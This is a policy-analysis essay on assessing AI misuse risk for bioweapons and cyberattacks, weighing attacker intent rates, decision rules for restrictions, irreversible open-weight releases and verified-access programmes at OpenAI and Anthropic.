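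The same reasoning applies to all three tiers together. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm of roughly $100 billion if each death is valued at $8.75 million. If every intent rate were ten times lower, the harm would fall to about $10 billion. The targeted safeguard would then prevent $8 billion of harm for $5 billion, while the broad restriction would cost more than nine times the harm it prevented.

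A figure well below $100 billion is plausible. The six subject experts who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 5,000 deaths a year without AI and 7,000 with it, and the difference of 2,000 deaths is valued at about $18 billion. The true difference in their views may be larger, because subtracting medians is crude and the same experts thought AI would triple the yearly chance of an epidemic.

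### One event or a yearly total

Righetti concludes that the AI system in the main scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Applying this definition requires an intent rate if it refers to expected harm per year, but not if it refers to the size of one event.

The definition gives no time period. OpenAI also tracks a danger only if its harm would be felt immediately or couldn't be remedied once it occurred. That criterion fits a single event better than a yearly average. If the definition does refer to single events, every epidemic in Righetti's model qualifies, because the model counts only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people. This is true whether such an epidemic is likely every century or every million years.

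Righetti instead compares the definition with the expected harm per year. The 12,000 extra deaths meet the first part of the definition, but $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". If every intent rate were ten times lower, each epidemic would be as deadly as before, but the expected harm would fall to 1,200 deaths and $10 billion per year, which probably meets neither part.

OpenAI does need an intent rate elsewhere in the framework. It describes the danger at its High threshold for biology as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and it promises to evaluate how likely severe harm is once a model is in use. Estimating how often attacks will happen requires some idea of how many people will attempt them.

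OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, is clearer about the unit. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Either measure can miss something important if a developer uses it alone. Most of the $68 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate for cybercrime comes from many small attacks, so a test only for large incidents would miss it. With a yearly measure, a one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people becomes 250 expected deaths, which sounds like a minor hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety guide that defines risk by both the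 probability and the severity of harm. A developer can satisfy that definition by publishing the two figures side by side.

### Three decision rules on the same numbers

Suppose a developer has to choose between no restriction, the targeted safeguard and the broad restriction, and doesn't know the intent rate. The rate may be ten times lower than Righetti's central estimate, equal to it or ten times higher, so AI would add $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion of harm a year. Righetti gives the same range for the dollar figure.

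The table shows each policy's total yearly cost in billions of dollars, which is the cost of the restriction plus the harm that still occurs. The average uses a probability of 50% for the middle case and 25% for each of the other two. Regret is a policy's cost minus the cost of the best policy in the same case.

| | No restriction | Targeted safeguard | Broad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent ten times lower | 10 | 7 | 90.5 |
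| Central estimate | 100 | 25 | 95 |
| Intent ten times higher | 1,000 | 205 | 140 |
| **Average cost** | 302.5 | **65.5** | 105 |
| **Worst cost** | 1,000 | 205 | **140** |
| **Greatest regret** | 860 | **65** | 83.5 |

A developer who minimises expected harm and cost chooses the targeted safeguard, while one who wants the least bad worst case chooses the broad restriction. A developer who minimises the greatest possible regret also chooses the targeted safeguard, because choosing it when intent is high costs $65 billion, whereas choosing the broad restriction when intent is low would waste $83.5 billion.

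Each rule has a weakness. The expected-harm rule needs probabilities for the three cases, and reasonable people will disagree about them. But the choice can stay the same across a wide range of probabilities. With the lowest case ignored, the broad restriction would have the lower average harm only if the highest case had a probability above about 52%.

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would lead to the broad restriction even if the highest case had a one-in-a-million chance. Minimising regret doesn't use them either, but its result depends on which cases the developer includes. If the highest case were $1.2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, minimising regret would also lead to the broad restriction. A developer who used this rule would have to defend the upper end of the range with particular care, although the evidence there is especially weak.

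Under all three rules, some restriction is better than none. With these figures, leaving the model unrestricted is the best policy only if AI adds less than about $6 billion of harm a year. The developer could therefore adopt the targeted safeguard immediately, and would need a better estimate of the intent rate only to decide whether to restrict the model further.

That broadly agrees with Righetti's recommendation to act without overreacting. Righetti suggests filtering a model's answers, removing dangerous material from its training data, and controlling access, and compares these measures to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. The comparison is fair for measures that work well and burden users little. It is less useful for judging a restriction that works better but stops many researchers from using the model.

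### Irreversible releases and extreme harm

The best argument for restricting a model more than the expected harm seems to justify is that some releases can't be undone. A developer that offers a model through its own service can withdraw it or add safeguards later. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model further.

Being able to withdraw access can matter even when a release looks worthwhile on average. Suppose openly available AI would bring benefits of $50 billion a year, with a 90% chance of causing $10 billion of harm a year and a 10% chance of causing $300 billion. The average harm is $39 billion, so publishing the weights has an expected gain of $11 billion a year, or $110 billion over ten years. Now suppose the developer could instead offer the AI through a service it can withdraw, with the same benefits and harm,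 and would learn the true harm after one year. If it then kept the service running only if the harm was low, the expected gain over ten years would be $335 billion.

The argument is stronger for cybercrime than for epidemics, because it depends on learning the truth in time. A year of cyberattacks may show whether a model has made things worse. But the developer learns almost nothing from a year without an epidemic, since it would happen 99% of the time if the yearly risk were 1% and 99.9% if it were 0.1%. In biology, delay helps mainly by giving researchers time to run better trials and governments time to improve defences.

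Over-restriction is usually easier to reverse than under-restriction, because a developer can relax a filter in an afternoon and most of the delayed research can still be done later. But some patients may die waiting for a delayed drug, and advocates of caution should count those deaths.

Extreme harm is another reason for caution. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills on average, and most were between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range fell to 0.4–1.1 million. So a developer who ignores the worst epidemics because they are unlikely may leave out more than half of the expected deaths.

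In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps people find a more dangerous virus, it adds about $440 billion of harm a year instead of $100 billion. The broad restriction would then be worth its cost even if every intent rate were only about a fifth of Righetti's central estimate. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries could give the largest epidemics extra weight, which would lower the break-even rate further. These are good reasons to restrict a model even when the intent rate is low, but they don't justify leaving the intent rate out of the assessment.

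### Why a worst case needs a limit on likelihood

If assessments ignore intent, it is hard to say where restrictions should stop. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could already carry out an attack without AI's help. If all of them tried, 20% would cause an epidemic, and at 2.5 million deaths each the total would be about 45 billion deaths, more than five times the world's population. The 20,000 biology PhDs among them would account for 10 billion. By that reasoning, governments should close university biology departments. Governments keep these departments open because they believe that hardly any biologists want to kill people, which is a judgement about the intent rate.

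Defenders of the worst-case approach could reply that they mean one determined attacker, not 89,000. With Righetti's inputs, AI raises the expected deaths from a single graduate's attempt from about 1,650 to about 18,000. That increase is alarming, but a developer can't compare it with the yearly cost of a safeguard without knowing how often such a person appears.

A likelihood cutoff can be approximate. Nuclear regulators set one when they decide which attackers a site must be able to defeat. An AI developer could similarly ignore any kind of attack it expects less than once in 1,000 years, unless the attack is severe enough to matter even at that rate.

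OpenAI's framework has no such limit for deciding which dangers to track. A danger counts as plausible if OpenAI can identify a way for AI to cause it. This test is sensible for deciding what to study, since studying a danger takes few resources, but it would rule out very little if OpenAI also used it to decide what to restrict.

Cautious assumptions can also add up unintentionally. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That is reasonable when the main uncertainty is the model's capability. But if the assessor also assumes a skilled attacker with unlimited patience and no interference from the police, the combination may be far less likely than any one of these assumptions.

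### Using both kinds of assessment

A developer can combine the two approaches by testing a model against a determined attacker first, then estimating the intent rate only if the model gives that attacker meaningful help.

Goldstein and Sastry proposed a similar sequence in the PPOu framework, named after its three stages of plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers ask first whether an AI system could do a harmful task at all, then how well it does the task, and finally whether people use it for that purpose. At the first stage, they suggest a safety margin that lets researchers treat a misuse as plausible if the system narrowly fails but later improvements might let it succeed.

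For biology, the first test would give capable participants enough time and money, and a model that doesn't refuse requests. It should measure success at several deadlines. If AI gives no meaningful advantage at any deadline, the developer can end the assessment without estimating the intent rate.

If AI does help, the developer applies a range of intent rates, preferably set by an independent body, and compares the result with the cost of each possible safeguard. In the example above, the targeted safeguard is justified at every rate in Righetti's range, so the developer can adopt it without settling which rate is correct. The broad restriction is justified only at the higher rates, so the developer should have to explain why it believes the rate is that high.

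Reporting the two results separately would help readers who disagree about intent. With Righetti's figures, a developer could report that AI raises graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, and that this adds about 1,000 expected deaths a year if the intent rate is 0.003 per million, 10,000 if it is 0.03, and 100,000 if it is 0.3. An intelligence agency with a better estimate of the intent rate could then calculate expected deaths without repeating the trial. If the developer published only the middle figure, readers could not tell how much of it came from the trial and how much from a guess about the intent rate.

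Anterola and colleagues separate the threshold for safeguards from estimates of expected harm in their proposal for cyber risk. At their lowest threshold, a developer would add safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed computing budget. They use expected harm to explain why this matters and which kinds of release need the closest examination, but the threshold would stay the same even if the harm estimates changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models they list never did.

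Their statistical rule doesn't prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, as they intend it to. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, one success is always enough to meet that requirement. For example, one completion in ten attempts gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%. To rule out a fluke, a developer would have to require more than one completion or set the minimum rate above zero.

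### Verified access

A developer can also check people individually instead of relying on one intent rate for everyone. Under verified access, users prove who they are and why they need a capability before they can use it. OpenAI's framework lists this as a possible safeguard, with the developer arguing that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm.

With the rounded inputs in Righetti's model, unrestricted access to AI raises the expected number of successful attempts from 8.7 to 68.8 per 1,000 years. If only biology PhDs could use the dangerous capabilities, and nobody else found a way in, the number would rise to just 14.7. The restriction would prevent about 90% of the increase while leaving those specialists with full access. It would mostly burden graduates doing legitimate laboratory work, unless employers or universities could vouch for them.

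In practice, some attackers would get past the restrictions. Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep AI-added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Identity checks that wrongly admitted 5% of attackers wouldn't be enough on their own. If monitoring then stopped 70% of those admitted, exposure would fall to 1.5%, provided that attackers who fooled the identity checks were no better than others at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues base the 1.5% target on their own illustrative inputs and do not claim that any existing programme meets it.

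The $1 billion limit is also questionable because it doesn't account for what restricted users lose. Anterola and colleagues took the figure from a California law that applies it to a single incident, and they use it only as a rough comparison for yearly harm. A developer who treated it as a strict limit might give up far more than $1 billion in defensive benefits to stay below it.

Verified access is probably most effective against novices, who have no credentials to show. It is less effective against a specialist with a real job and a hidden motive, or a state that can assign qualified staff to the work. The developer still needs an intent rate to decide how strict the checks should be, but an error in that rate matters less because it applies to a smaller group about whom the developer knows more.

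OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access to powerful models in 2026. OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme in April, when GPT-5.5 reached its High threshold for cyber capability. In September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some of the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Security engineers can apply to Daybreak for features that would be risky to give to everyone, while engineers outside the programme have to wait.

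In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Restricting such a model makes sense if even a few capable groups might misuse it. But well-resourced groups are also the most likely to obtain convincing credentials, so Anthropic can't rely on identity checks alone to stop them.

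Developers of open-weight models can't use verified access, because anyone can download the model and run it without an account. A developer could ask people to identify themselves before downloading the weights, but the first person to pass the check could share the weights with everyone else. The developer also couldn't withdraw access from someone who later turned out to be dangerous.

These developers have to rely mainly on what they do before release. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, and Righetti notes that researchers are working on other technical protections for open models. They can also offer a model through a controlled service first and publish the weights only if the evidence is reassuring. Because people will be able to use the weights for as long as copies exist, developers have to consider how many people might want to cause mass harm in later years,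 as well as this year's intent rate.
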